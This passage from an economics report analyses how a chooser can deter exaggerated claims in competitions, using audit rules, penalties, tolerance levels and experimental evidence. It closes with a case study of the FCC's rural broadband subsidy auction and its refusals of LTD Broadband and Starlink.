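She may also be tempted to ignore the threshold. If the best rival claims 0.39 and the default admits to being worth only 0.1, the rule gives the grant to the default, but the officer would rather fund the rival. She can avoid this temptation by asking the default for a claim only after a rival has passed the threshold, which is how Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest thinking about the rule. Until then she expects the default to be worth 0.5, so she has no reason to prefer a rival at 0.39 that she would have to check.

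The shortlist is harder to stick to. With five charities and r = 0.2, 31% of the grants go to charities below the bar, and in about half of those cases a charity above the bar had also applied. The officer knows this at the time because the charities have told her the truth. If she drops the weak charities from the list, they will learn that honesty gives them no chance. Publishing the rule and having someone outside the foundation run the draw would make it harder for her to interfere.

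### Defending a default or a lottery

Naming one proposer as the default can look like favouritism. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that if a government favours one town when it decides where to build a hospital, the other towns may put political pressure on it. A chooser may therefore prefer to treat everyone equally, even if the expected outcome is somewhat worse. If the proposers look alike to her, she can pick the default by lot and lose nothing. An outside option such as the evening school also avoids favouring any of the applicants.

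Lotteries are harder to defend, since the loser may be visibly better than the winner. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk describe several ways organisations could get the same effect less openly. A funder can sort applications into broad categories, set aside money for each and choose at random within them. A college can enter everyone who misses a merit scholarship into a draw for another kind of award. An organisation can also reject applicants on vague or irrelevant grounds, which works as a lottery as long as the grounds are unrelated to merit and applicants can't predict them. But the organisation would then be presenting a random choice as a judgement, misleading applicants in order to keep them honest.

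Hiring allows a less artificial version. If candidates arrive over time and their quality is unrelated to when they apply, the employer can take the first one above the bar, or pick a candidate at random if nobody has passed it when the search closes. The order of arrival then largely replaces a lottery.

The most serious objection is that, in the model, the chooser must give even harmful proposals a chance of winning, because their proposers would otherwise claim that the proposals are good. Suppose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, five proposers compete and r is 0.2. The best rule achieves an average value of 0.38, compared with zero for a random choice, but it gives 22% of the awards to proposals that do more harm than good. The chooser can exclude these proposals and still keep their proposers honest only if liars keep none of the prize on average.

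## Deciding whom to check and how severely to punish

The share of the prize that an exaggerator keeps depends on whom the chooser checks and what she does when she catches someone. The officer can spend her free week checking the leader or a charity chosen at random, and with more staff she could check all five. She also has to decide how far a winner may fall short of its claim before she treats it as a liar, which is harder because honest winners usually fall short too.

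### Where to spend one check

The tournament model, in which bigger lies bring bigger penalties, allows a direct comparison. Suppose the chooser draws one of the n proposers by lot and checks it with probability q. Each proposer then faces a check with probability q/n whether it wins or loses, and the same steps as before give an exaggeration of b = hV/(qk). With V/(qk) = 2, as in the earlier tables:

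| Whom the chooser checks | Checks needed | Exaggeration, two proposers | Exaggeration, five proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | One per proposer | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| The winner | One | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| One proposer drawn by lot | One | 0.80 | 1.64 |

A single check deters exaggeration more when the chooser checks the winner than when it picks a proposer by lottery. In equilibrium, each proposer has the same chance of being checked under either rule. But a proposer that exaggerates slightly more becomes more likely to win, which also raises its chance of being checked if the chooser checks the winner, but not if the chooser uses a lottery. With twenty proposers, the formula for the lottery gives an exaggeration of 2.64, but each proposer's expected penalty would then be 1.7 times its expected share of the prize. Proposers would do better by being honest, so no equilibrium of this kind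 exists.

The difference is larger when a caught exaggerator loses the whole prize. With the earlier figures (a prize of 100, a penalty of 25 and a check probability of 0.64), a charity that claims the maximum against four honest rivals has an expected payoff of 20 if the officer checks the leader. If she picks a charity at random instead, the expected payoff is 84, because four out of five checks fall on a rival.

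For a given penalty, checking every proposer deters exaggeration best, but a heavier penalty can replace the extra checks. If the chooser checks only the winner but makes the penalty five times as severe, exaggeration falls from 1.12 to 0.29, slightly less than if she checked all five proposers at the original penalty. This works only if she can collect the larger penalty.

In *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Curry and Mongrain (2009) also conclude that an organiser can save on monitoring by watching the winner more closely than the loser. They also suggest giving prizes to non-winners, which reduces the gain from coming first. In the tournament model with five proposers and a check on the winner, halving the difference between winning and losing lowers exaggeration from 1.12 to 0.65. The officer could narrow the difference by giving part of the money to the runners-up, but a smaller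 grant may not pay for a class.

### Passing on a forfeited prize

When the officer catches the leader exaggerating, she has to decide what to do with the grant. As shown earlier, giving it unchecked to another charity that exaggerated weakens deterrence. Curry and Mongrain recommend awarding it to whoever performed best without cheating. They find that this reduces both the monitoring needed to keep everyone honest and the problem of multiple equilibria, where either honesty or widespread cheating can sustain itself.

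For example, two equally good charities compete for a prize of 100. The penalty for being caught exaggerating is 25, and a charity that exaggerates always finishes ahead of an honest rival. In the first case, the officer renews the evening school's grant whenever she catches the leader exaggerating.

- If the rival is honest, honesty is worth 50 and exaggeration is worth 100r, where r is the retained share. Honesty is at least as good once the check probability reaches 0.40.
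- If the rival exaggerates, honesty is worth nothing and exaggeration is worth 50r. Exaggeration pays until the check probability reaches 0.80.

Between 0.40 and 0.80, each charity therefore does whatever it expects the other to do.

Suppose the officer instead checks the runner-up in the same way and gives it the grant if it passes. When a charity's rival exaggerates, an honest charity wins whenever the officer catches the rival, so honesty is worth 100q. If the charity exaggerates too, it may lead from the start or take the lead when its rival is caught, but it faces a check either way, so exaggeration is worth 50r(1 + q). At a check probability of 0.64, honesty is worth 64 and exaggeration 16. Honesty becomes the better reply to an exaggerating rival at a probability of just 0.37, and above 0.40 it is better whatever the rival does.

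The rule helps less when charities differ in quality, because a weak charity is unlikely to be next in line. In the contest with five proposers and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, deterring the weakest still requires a check probability of 0.80. With a check probability of 0.64, if the officer works down the ranking until a claim passes, only about the strongest tenth of proposers have reason to stay honest. She would also need 2.5 checks on average if all five claimed the maximum, compared with one if everyone told the truth.

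### Favourites, underdogs and linked checks

A chooser often knows before the contest which proposer is likely to win. Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, study two contestants, one of whom starts ahead. Each can cheat to raise its average performance by a fixed amount. The contestant in front has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, but the one behind has more incentive when audits are common.

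Some illustrative odds help to explain this reversal. Suppose the favourite wins 69% of the time if both charities are honest or both exaggerate, 93% if only the favourite exaggerates, and 31% if only the underdog does. (These odds follow if luck is normally distributed, the favourite's lead is half a standard deviation of luck and exaggeration adds a full one.)

If checks are so rare that both charities exaggerate, the favourite would lose 38 percentage points of its chance of winning by stopping, while the underdog would lose only 24. The favourite exaggerates to protect its lead. If checks are common enough that both are honest, the underdog would gain 38 points by starting to exaggerate, and the favourite only 24. The favourite would also be risking more, because its chance of winning is already 69%, compared with 31% for the underdog.

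Stowe and Gilpatric conclude that an organiser who wants to deter all cheating can do it more cheaply by auditing the favourite less often than the underdog. This is compatible with the advice to watch the winner, because the favourite is only the contestant expected to win. The officer can follow both pieces of advice by concentrating on unexpected winners. If a charity with a thin record comes top, its claim deserves a closer look than the same claim from a charity that has led for years.

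They also find that linked audits work better than separate ones when the organiser can't deter all cheating. In linked audits, the organiser checks both contestants or neither, rather than deciding separately whether to check each one. In a contest between two charities, for example, the officer could toss one coin to decide whether to check both, instead of tossing a coin for each. The average number of checks is the same. But with separate checks, an exaggerator sometimes wins because the officer has caught only its rival. Linked checks prevent this because the officer never checks the rival alone.

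According to the literature review in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025), *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) reaches the same conclusion for two evenly matched contestants who choose both how hard to work and whether to cheat. The review also describes a 2013 paper by Ryvkin on doping with more than two contestants and separate tests. That paper finds that the minimum enforcement needed to prevent doping does not always rise with the number of contestants, and that penalties become especially important in large contests.

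Ertemel uses a numerical example to show the value of linking when a fund is divided among claimants. Two claimants share a fund of 4. Each has a documented claim of 1 and may assert a claim of 3. A caught liar receives the documented 1 minus a sanction of 1. Suppose neither is entitled to more than 1, but one claims 3.

1. If the other tells the truth, it receives 1.
2. If it lies too and nobody faces an audit, each receives 2.
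3. If the authority audits each with a separate probability of one half, the second liar is equally likely to receive 2, 3, 0 or 0. The 3 comes from the case where the audit catches only the first liar. The average is 1.25, so lying pays.
4. If the authority audits both or neither with probability one half, the second liar receives 2 or 0. The average is 1, so lying no longer pays.

Separate audits can still keep both claimants honest, but they have to be more frequent.

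How the authority divides the fund also affects how many audits it needs. Under the rule of constrained equal awards, everyone whose claim exceeds a common limit receives that limit, and everyone else receives their full claim. Ertemel proves that this rule needs the fewest audits among rules that treat equal claims equally, never pay more than a claim and never leave money unused while claims remain unmet. It needs so few because it keeps the reward for a high claim as small as possible. For instance, if the fund is 3 and only one claimant asserts 3, the rule gives that claimant 2, while dividing in proportion to claims gives 2.25. With a sanction of 1, deterring a lone liar requires an audit probability of 50% under constrained equal awards and 56% under proportional division.

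If a grant can't be divided and goes to the evening school whenever the leader fails its check, no charity gains when a rival is caught, so the officer doesn't need to link her checks. Linking them becomes useful if she passes forfeited money to the other charities.

### Checking high claims more often

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) look for the fewest checks that keep people honest without ever punishing someone who tells the truth. In their main example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the examiner can call some of them in to retake it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each student wants the highest possible grade.

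The examiner sets a cutoff. Anyone who reports a score at or below it receives the cutoff as a grade, without a check. Above it, the chance of a check is

(report − cutoff) / (report + largest fine)

An honest student keeps the reported grade, and a liar who faces a check gets nothing and pays the fine.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.4 and there is no fine. The examiner then checks 20% of students who report 0.5, half of those who report 0.8 and 60% of those who report 1. A student who lies and reports 0.8 gets 0.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.4, which the student could have had for certain without lying. If true scores are spread evenly, the examiner checks 23% of students and gives grades that are 0.08 too high on average.

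Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their conditions can do better on both accuracy and the number of checks. The results depend on how scores are distributed. With the real distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, the examiner could check 20% of students and overstate grades by less than 5% on average.

The rule applies where one student's grade doesn't depend on another's. The foundation could use it to pay each charity by the number of adults taught, but not to award a single grant. Still, like Li's rule for contests with costly checks, it involves checking high claims more often than low ones.

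### Why honest winners look dishonest

All these rules depend on being able to tell a lie from an honest mistake, which requires finding out what the charity believed when it made its claim. Waiting a year and counting how many adults it taught is simpler, but a penalty based on that count would punish most honest winners.

In the running example, an honest winner that claims it will teach 464 adults teaches 382 on average, with a standard deviation of 71, so it falls short of its claim 88% of the time.

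Suppose the foundation took back a grant worth 100 and imposed a further penalty of 25 after any shortfall. An honest charity that won with a claim of 464 would lose about 10 on average. Honest charities would have to understate their estimates or stop applying. If they all understated by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but cautious charities would probably understate more and lose to careless ones.

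Meir and colleagues meet a milder form of this problem when their examiner's check is noisy. An honest student may do badly on the day, so any penalty for missing the reported score can hit someone who told the truth. In one of their solutions, the examiner drops the idea of catching liars and lets the measured score set the grade. The chance of a check equals the reported score. A student without a check receives the report plus ¼, and a student with one receives twice the measured score minus ¾. Someone whose true average is t and who reports x can then expect

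¼ + 2tx − x²

which is highest when x equals t. Honesty is the best choice even though no one ever establishes who lied. The price is less accurate grading and more checks. If true scores are spread evenly, the examiner checks half the students, grades are too high by one twelfth on average, and a student who does very badly can receive a negative grade. The rule also assumes that students aren't competing for a prize.

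### How much shortfall to tolerate

The officer could instead forgive shortfalls up to some limit. The next table compares two winners whose honest estimates were both 464 adults. One claimed 464, and the other added 112, the amount proposers exaggerate by in the five-proposer tournament when only the winner is checked.

| Shortfall the officer tolerates | Chance of punishing the honest winner | Chance of punishing the exaggerator |
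|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | Over 99% |
| 82 adults | 50% | 94% |
| 150 adults | 17% | 73% |
| 200 adults | 5% | 47% |

With no tolerance, exaggerating raises the chance of punishment by only about 12 percentage points, because honest winners are also likely to be punished. With a tolerance of 150 adults, it raises the chance by 56 points. The more tolerant rule therefore spares most honest winners and also gives charities a stronger reason to be honest. Raising the tolerance above about 140 adults still protects more honest winners, but the added risk from exaggerating starts to shrink, falling to 42 points at a tolerance of 200.

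Tolerating some misconduct can reduce the total for another reason, which applies even if the organiser can measure misconduct accurately. Gilpatric and Reiser (2017), in *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests*, analyse a contest between two equal competitors whose organiser permits some misconduct. They show that a total ban may not minimise misconduct. A competitor who can safely commit a little misconduct gains less from committing more, which would still risk disqualification.

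The right amount of tolerance depends on how tempting misconduct is, which the organiser may not know. Gilpatric and Reiser find that more tolerance reduces misconduct when the temptation is strong but increases it when the temptation is weak. For the foundation, a generous limit might discourage exaggeration among charities competing for a very large grant but encourage it among those competing for a small one.

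A later model is less favourable to tolerance. In *Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior* (2023), the organiser inspects two contestants for aggressive behaviour, such as sales tactics that raise sales but damage the employer's brand. The inspection is noisy, and the organiser disqualifies anyone whose measured aggression exceeds a limit. Raising the limit always encourages effort, because contestants face less risk of losing the prize after working for it. If aggressive behaviour also produces something the organiser values, some tolerance is best. If it produces nothing of value, zero tolerance can be best, and the limit should be tighter when inspections are noisier.

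Exaggeration produces nothing of value for the foundation, so this result seems to favour strictness, but in that model the inspection error is unrelated to the luck that decides the contest. In the foundation's case, the same error affects both. A charity that honestly overestimates its enrolment is more likely to win and more likely to fall short, so a test of results is especially likely to fail honest winners, unlike the model's inspection. This makes some tolerance more attractive when the officer judges by results. She can be stricter if she examines what the charity knew at the time.

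### When exaggeration makes proposers work harder

Stricter enforcement can also affect how good the proposals are. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2017), in *Competing for Capital*, argue that a chooser may be better off letting proposers exaggerate, even if she could stop them at no cost. In their model, proposers can improve their projects before reporting on them, and the chooser can see how much effort each one puts in.

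In the introductory example, two proposers compete for a prize of 1. Each sets an effort level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its project turns out good. Effort costs half its square. A good project is worth 1 to the chooser and a bad one is worth nothing.

If reports are always true, the chooser picks a good project when there is one and picks at random when the projects are equal in quality. Extra effort then raises a proposer's chance of winning by half as much, so each proposer chooses an effort of ½. At least one project is good with probability ¾, so the chooser's expected payoff is ¾.

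If both proposers always say that their projects are good, the chooser learns nothing from the reports and picks whoever made the greater effort. Each proposer tries to outdo the other until both make the maximum effort. Both projects are then certain to be good, so her expected payoff is 1. Her gain comes from the proposers' extra effort. After subtracting effort, each proposer's expected payoff is 0, compared with ⅜ when reports are true.

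The example depends on the chooser seeing effort. If she could see neither effort nor quality, proposers would have no reason to make any effort, and she would get nothing. Boleslavsky and colleagues expect the result to hold if her signals of effort are precise enough, and a simple variation gives a rough idea of how precise they must be. Suppose the proposers always exaggerate, and the chooser sees both efforts with some probability and otherwise picks at random. If she sees them half the time, she expects 0.73, slightly less than the 0.75 from true reports. If she sees them a quarter of the time, she expects 0.49.

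In the full model, proposers choose how strict an auditor to hire, and the chooser can see their choice. Proposers choose full honesty when good projects are cheap to develop, because they then care more about being believed than about hiding failures, but they leave themselves some room to exaggerate when good projects are expensive. With many proposers of differing skill, the most skilled give the least credible reports whenever anyone exaggerates, because the investment the chooser can see already counts in their favor.

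The argument suits a venture capital fund that can watch a company hire engineers and build a product, but it suits the foundation less well. The officer sees the charities' forms, and most of what determines how many adults each could teach happened before the competition opened. If she could observe preparation, for example by visiting classes, she could also reward it by giving it weight in the ranking. The example still shows why a system of checks should not be judged only by how honest the claims are, since better proposals may matter more to the chooser than accurate ones.

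### How people respond in experiments

Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, measured what happens without any checks. They gave 196 students in Innsbruck five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, then paid them for each correct answer they reported. One scheme paid €0.30 per answer. The other had students compete in pairs, with €0.50 per answer for the one who reported more and €0.10 for the other. The researchers collected the worksheets afterwards, so they could compare reported scores with actual ones.

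Students placed in the simple scheme overstated their results by an average of 0.72 answers, and those placed in the contest by 5.04. Nearly all the lying in the contest came from students who believed they were worse than average at the task. They overstated by an average of 9.58 answers, compared with 0.85 for those who believed they were better than average. This fits the prediction that proposers with little chance of winning honestly have the most reason to lie.

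Other students could choose their scheme. The contest did not attract more able students than the simple scheme. Able students who stayed out expected far more lying in the contest, so a reputation for exaggeration may keep good proposers away. Students who took more risks in a separate lottery were more likely to choose the contest, and among students assigned to the contest, those who took more risks lied more. Dutcher and colleagues therefore advise regulators to prefer a high chance of detection with a low fine over a low chance with a high fine when the expected cost is the same. Stowe and Gilpatric cite experimental evidence from Evans and colleagues (2008) that contestants respond more to the chance of an audit than to the size of the penalty.

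A newer experiment comes closer to a winner-only check. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had 170 students in Paderborn each draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One student per session, chosen by lot, stood to win €15 times the reported number and faced a possible check. The chance that the experimenter or a computer looked at the card was 10% for each point reported, so 60% for a report of 6. Small overstatements were more likely to be forgiven than large ones. A student who failed the check received half of what an honest report would have paid.

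Almost every card was a 2. A student who drew a 2 could win €30 by telling the truth, while the rules imply an average of €51 for reporting 4 and €60 for reporting 6. Even so, about half of the students who knew the rules reported honestly, and only about one in nine reported 6.

| What students knew about the check | Honest | Overstated, but below 6 | Reported 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
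| Machine, rules disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules undisclosed | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules undisclosed | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups, but hiding the rules led liars to tell larger lies, especially when a machine did the checking. A chooser who relies on large lies being riskier than small ones should therefore tell proposers that they are. Unlike in the foundation's problem, though, a lottery picked the winner, so a higher report raised the value of the prize but not the chance of winning it.

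Wu and Bayer tested penalties for cheating in a contest between teams. Their 248 participants formed teams of two: a contestant, who worked for a share of a prize, and a manager, who received a third of the team's winnings. Both said whether the team should cheat, and the computer followed one answer, chosen at random. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort. Audits caught a quarter of cheating teams, regardless of how well they did, and the fine was 55 or 65, compared with a total prize of 90.

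| Who paid the fine | Fine | Contestants who chose to cheat | Managers who chose to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant alone | 55 | 45% | 80% |
| Contestant alone | 65 | 42% | 80% |
| Both, in proportion to winnings | 55 | 62% | 62% |
| Both, in proportion to winnings | 65 | 50% | 56% |

In theory, contestants who paid the whole fine should never have cheated, and managers who paid nothing should always have cheated. Actual behaviour was less extreme, but when the two shared the fine, managers cheated less and contestants cheated more, as expected. Sharing the fine reduced the overall cheating rate from 61% to 53% when the fine was higher, but left it at about 62% when the fine was lower, although the theory predicted an increase. A charity's application may likewise come from a fundraiser who gains from winning but loses little if the charity is banned. Also penalising the person who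 wrote the claim could deter exaggeration better, provided the penalty is large enough.

Rewards for honesty might also help. *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (2025) found in an online experiment that a small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishment, while small rewards had no effect or backfired. The foundation could occasionally extend the grant of a winner whose claim passed a thorough check.

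In a two-round experiment reported in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, people who lost the first round cheated more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. A foundation that runs a competition every year and checks only winners never examines the losers' claims from the first year, and those losers may return the next year with more inflated ones.

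## A broadband subsidy auction that examined winners' plans in detail

In late 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, auctioned subsidies for building broadband networks in rural areas. It checked every bidder lightly before the auction and examined only the winners' plans in detail. LTD Broadband and Starlink together won almost a quarter of the money, but the FCC refused to pay either company.

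### How the auction worked

The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund had a budget of up to $16 billion over ten years. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each company filed a short application with basic information about its ownership and finances, and certified that it was qualified. It named the states where it meant to bid, but not how many homes and businesses it hoped to serve there. The FCC approved 386 bidders.
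2. The companies bid for nearly 62,000 small areas in a reverse auction, in which the subsidy on offer falls from round to round. The rules favoured fast service with little delay, so a company that promised these could win with a higher subsidy than a slower rival.
3. In December 2020 the FCC announced 180 winners, with $9.23 billion in subsidies between them.
4. Each winner, or a related company to which it passed its award, filed a long application. According to USAC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*, a page from the body that administers the subsidies, this included a funding plan, a detailed technical design with a network diagram certified by an engineer, and approval as a carrier from the relevant states or the FCC.
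5. FCC staff reviewed the long application and asked for more information if they needed it. If they found the company "reasonably capable" of keeping its promises, the FCC authorized the subsidy. Otherwise the company lost the award and faced a fine.

The FCC deliberately kept the first application short. Its *Order on Review* (2023) explains that a detailed one would have burdened applicants and staff, and that a bidder may not know where in a state it will win.

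One difference from the foundation's competition is that companies in the auction competed on how little subsidy they would accept, as well as on the speed and latency they promised. A low bid is partly another claim, since it implies that the company can build the network with that subsidy. A low bid also reduces the income of a winner that delivers, which limits how low an honest company will go. A company that doubts it will ever have to deliver has less reason to avoid a very low bid.

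All the bidders had also passed an initial screening, and one company could win thousands of areas. The FCC reviewed every winner that applied for its subsidy. FCC staff assessed whether a company could deliver its plan, which is different from whether the company believed it could.

### What the review found

The table shows what happened to the money. The FCC says a winner "defaults" when it withdraws or fails the review. We call these cases failed awards, because "default" means the chooser's fallback option in the rest of this report.

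| Stage | Subsidies over ten years |
|---|---|
| Won at auction, December 2020 | $9.23 billion |
| Failed before authorization | Over $3.1 billion |
| Authorized when the review ended, December 2023 | Over $6 billion |
| Failed after authorization, by early 2025 | $113 million |

The authorized total comes from the FCC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Auction 904 Application Review Concludes* (2023), which counts 379 recipients and just under 3.5 million locations. The figures for failures come from an analysis by the Benton Institute, a non-profit that promotes broadband access, reported in Telecompetitor's *RDOF Defaults Keep Coming; "Penny Wise, Pound Foolish"*. Fierce Network puts the Institute's overall count at $3.3 billion and about 1.9 million locations, roughly one in three. That count is now too low because more companies have withdrawn, including five covered by a February 2026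 notice cited in the FCC's *Order* (2026).

Plans for about a third of the money failed before authorization, but plans for less than 2% of the authorized money had failed by early 2025. The detailed review therefore seems to have removed most of the plans that would have collapsed. But the final deadlines are still ahead, and at least eight of the roughly 100 companies that had to report said they would miss the first construction target, according to Telecompetitor.

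Over 97% of the authorized locations are due to receive gigabit service, the fastest tier. These claims may be true, since the companies passed a detailed review and fibre networks can reach such speeds, even though the pattern resembles the pooling in the models, where everyone claims the maximum.

LTD Broadband was the biggest winner. According to Broadband Breakfast's *D.C. Circuit Upholds LTD RDOF Denial*, it had about 15,000 customers when it won $1.3 billion to serve 528,000 locations, which it promised gigabit fibre. TelecomDrive's *FCC Rejects LTD Broadband, Starlink Bids for Subsidies* reports that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, won $885.5 million. Starlink promised about 643,000 locations download speeds of 100 megabits per second and upload speeds of 20.

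In August 2022 the FCC (2022) rejected both applications, saying the companies had failed to show they could deliver the promised service. LTD had already lost its awards in four states. The FCC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Support for 80 Winning Bids* (2022) cites the scale of both plans and the companies' inadequate answers to follow-up questions. It adds that Starlink relied on a young technology and on satellites it had not yet launched, and that its measured speeds had been falling, with uploads well below 20 megabits per second.

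The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) describes the problems with LTD's plan in more detail. LTD had not shown that it could pay for the first two years of work or service its loans. It used unrealistic cost assumptions and the same general design for very different places, and it lacked the required approval in three states.

### The case against the refusals

LTD took the FCC to court, arguing that the rules allowed the FCC to check only whether an application was complete and whether the bank and the engineer had endorsed it. LTD also said that it had no fair warning of the standard, that the FCC had singled it out for its size, and that the FCC should at least have approved part of the award.

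In *LTD Broadband, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all four of LTD's arguments. The FCC had announced an "in-depth extensive review" before the auction and had spent a year and a half discussing the application with LTD. The judges accepted that LTD faced unusual scrutiny, but said the only reason was that a small company was attempting far more than it had ever done. They found nothing in the record that would have let the FCC separate areas LTD could serve from areas it couldn't. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FCC's lawyer at the hearing called the idea of a special standard for LTD "a fiction" and said staff considered size and scale in every application.

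The FCC's commissioners upheld Starlink's refusal by three votes to two in December 2023, with Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington dissenting. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of his dissent, Carr accused the FCC of inventing a standard and applying it only to Starlink, out of political hostility to Musk and unjustified doubts about the technology. The court considered neither motive relevant to LTD, whose refusal had drawn no dissent. Ferraro (2022) reports in *FCC commissioner 'surprised' to learn of Starlink RDOF rejection* that one commissioner objected as soon as Starlink's refusal was first announced, while the fibre industry, which competes with satellites, welcomed it.

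Starlink's promise was about a network it was still building, so its speeds in 2022 were only indirect evidence of whether it could keep that promise. Carr's complaint also matters for deterrence, whether or not the refusal was right, because the standard can't have influenced anyone's bid if the FCC invented it after the auction.

### Whether the companies knew

Some critics thought the companies were exaggerating deliberately. Community Networks' *Worries Mount Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Default Money Will Be Wasted* says that LTD, Starlink and a third company, Starry, accounted for $2.5 billion of the failed awards, and that all three had often been criticized for playing "fast and loose" with the facts. But the FCC's refusal of an award does not prove that the company knowingly exaggerated. The FCC only had to decide that the company could not be relied on to deliver, which can be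 true of an overconfident company as well as a dishonest one.

In its notice, the FCC accuses LTD of "apparently willful" violations. This wording can mislead readers about LTD's intent, because under the statute an act is willful if it is conscious and deliberate, even if nobody intended to break a rule. The FCC also says that LTD's technical plans show a "lack of understanding" of how much the business would have to grow, which sounds more like error than deceit.

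An auction can also select bidders who have honestly underestimated their costs. LTD appeared to assume that building cost the same in all its states and rural regions. Suppose that reaching a home costs $4,000 in half of the areas and $8,000 in the other half, and that a company assumes $6,000 everywhere. Rivals who know the local costs underbid it in the cheap areas and drop out in the expensive ones. The company wins only where it has underestimated the cost by $2,000, even though its average estimate was right. A company with LTD's plan would be prone to this form of the optimizer's curse.

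The FCC does sometimes investigate what a company believed. Monster Broadband missed a deadline for approval in Tennessee after its lawyer falsely told both the company and the FCC that he had applied. The FCC examined the correspondence, concluded that Monster had good reason to believe him, and excused the delay. It didn't need to decide what LTD or Starlink believed in order to refuse them.

Later withdrawals can have ordinary reasons. MSEC Communications in Texas had reached more than 92% of its 9,024 locations when it gave up on the rest because of rising costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MSEC Communications Withdraws From RDOF Broadband Program* (2026).

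### Whether the fine was large enough

For an award that fails before authorization, the basic fine is $3,000 for each area, capped at 15% of the subsidy for those areas. The FCC can raise or lower this amount. In December 2023 it proposed fining LTD $21.7 million for 7,238 areas worth $1.13 billion in subsidy. It had already proposed $2.3 million for LTD's earlier failures, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Proposes $2.3M LTD Broadband Fine; $2M for 72 Other RDOF Bidders*. The two proposed fines total less than 2% of what LTD had won.

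The critical check probability is the level above which no bidder gains by exaggerating. If the prize were the whole $1.3 billion, it would be 1,300 / (1,300 + 21.7), or 98%, so the FCC would have had to catch almost every exaggerator.

However, the award is much larger than the prize because the winner has to build and run a network with it. The prize is the subsidy plus what customers pay, minus all the costs. If a company receives a subsidy of 100, collects 160 from customers and spends 250, its prize is 10. The table shows how the answer changes with the profit LTD might have expected. The last column replaces the proposed fine with $169.5 million, the most the 15% limit would have allowed.

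| Profit as a share of the award | Prize | Critical check probability, fine of $21.7 million | Critical check probability, fine of $169.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,300 million | 98% | 88% |
| 20% | $260 million | 92% | 61% |
| 10% | $130 million | 86% | 43% |
| 5% | $65 million | 75% | 28% |
| 2% | $26 million | 54% | 13% |

With a profit of 5%, the proposed fine would deter exaggeration if bidders expected the FCC to catch more than three in four exaggerators. That detection rate is hard to achieve, but possible for an agency that reviews every winner's plan in detail.

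These figures apply to a company that intends to build what it promised. A company that planned to collect the subsidy and build something cheaper would have more to gain, so its critical probability would be higher. But a failed bidder also loses what it spent on its applications and some of its reputation, which adds to the penalty.

Deterrence depends on how strict a review the bidders expected when they bid. If a company hoping for a $65 million profit expected a 90% chance that the FCC would catch an exaggeration, its retained share was −0.20, so exaggerating would lose money on average. If it expected a light review with a 50% chance of catching the exaggeration, its retained share was 0.33, which is enough to tempt a company with little chance of winning honestly. LTD told the court that the rules promised a light review. If it believed this when it bid in 2020, even a review that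 was certain to expose a weak plan would not have deterred it.

Another weakness is that the FCC fines companies a flat $3,000 per area, so the fine is a smaller share of the subsidy when the subsidy is larger. LTD's fine was 1.9% of its average subsidy of $156,000 per area. Etheric Communications, the other company in the same notice, faced a fine of 0.3% of its average subsidy of $896,000 per area. The 15% limit applies only when the average subsidy is below $20,000 per area.

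In an earlier auction the limit on fines was 5%. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2022) says that the FCC tripled it because commenters worried that fines would not deter. The change did not affect the fine proposed for LTD in 2023, since even the old limit would have allowed $56.5 million. Setting the fine at a fixed percentage of the award would have tied the two more closely.

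A larger fine deters only a company that can pay it. The proposed fine of $21.7 million is about $1,450 for each customer LTD had in early 2020, and a fine of $169.5 million would have been about $11,300 per customer. The FCC asks for a bank guarantee only after an application passes its review, so no guarantee covers the fine if the application fails. The FCC also proposed to make GigFire, a new company apparently created by LTD's owner, liable for the whole fine because the two businesses looked alike. Otherwise, an owner might escape a penalty by moving the business to a new company.

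### Penalties once the money flows

The penalties are much harsher after authorization. Carriers have six years to offer service to all their required locations, and then a year to make up any shortfall. According to the FCC, what a carrier has to repay after that depends on how much of its commitment in a state it has met:

- At 95% or more, it repays 1.25 times the average subsidy for each unserved location.
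- From 90% to just under 95%, it repays 1.5 times the average, plus 5% of its total subsidy for the state.
- Below 90%, it repays 1.75 times the average, plus 10% of the total.

Take a carrier with $10 million for 10,000 locations in one state, or $1,000 each, and count the full ten-year award as received.

| Locations left unserved | Subsidy for those locations | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.3 million | $0.375 million |
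| 8% | $0.8 million | $1.7 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $4.5 million |

A carrier that leaves a fifth of its locations unserved thus has to return the money for them and loses another $2.5 million. If it had abandoned the whole award before authorization, the basic fine would have been at most $1.5 million. This difference gives a company with doubts a good reason to withdraw early, which helps residents. But the lower fine also makes it fairly cheap to win an award first and decide later whether to go ahead.

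The bank guarantee makes these later penalties easier to collect, but they come late. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Carriers* (2026) schedules the first repayments for missed final deadlines after March 2029, more than eight years after the auction.

### What rivals and residents lost

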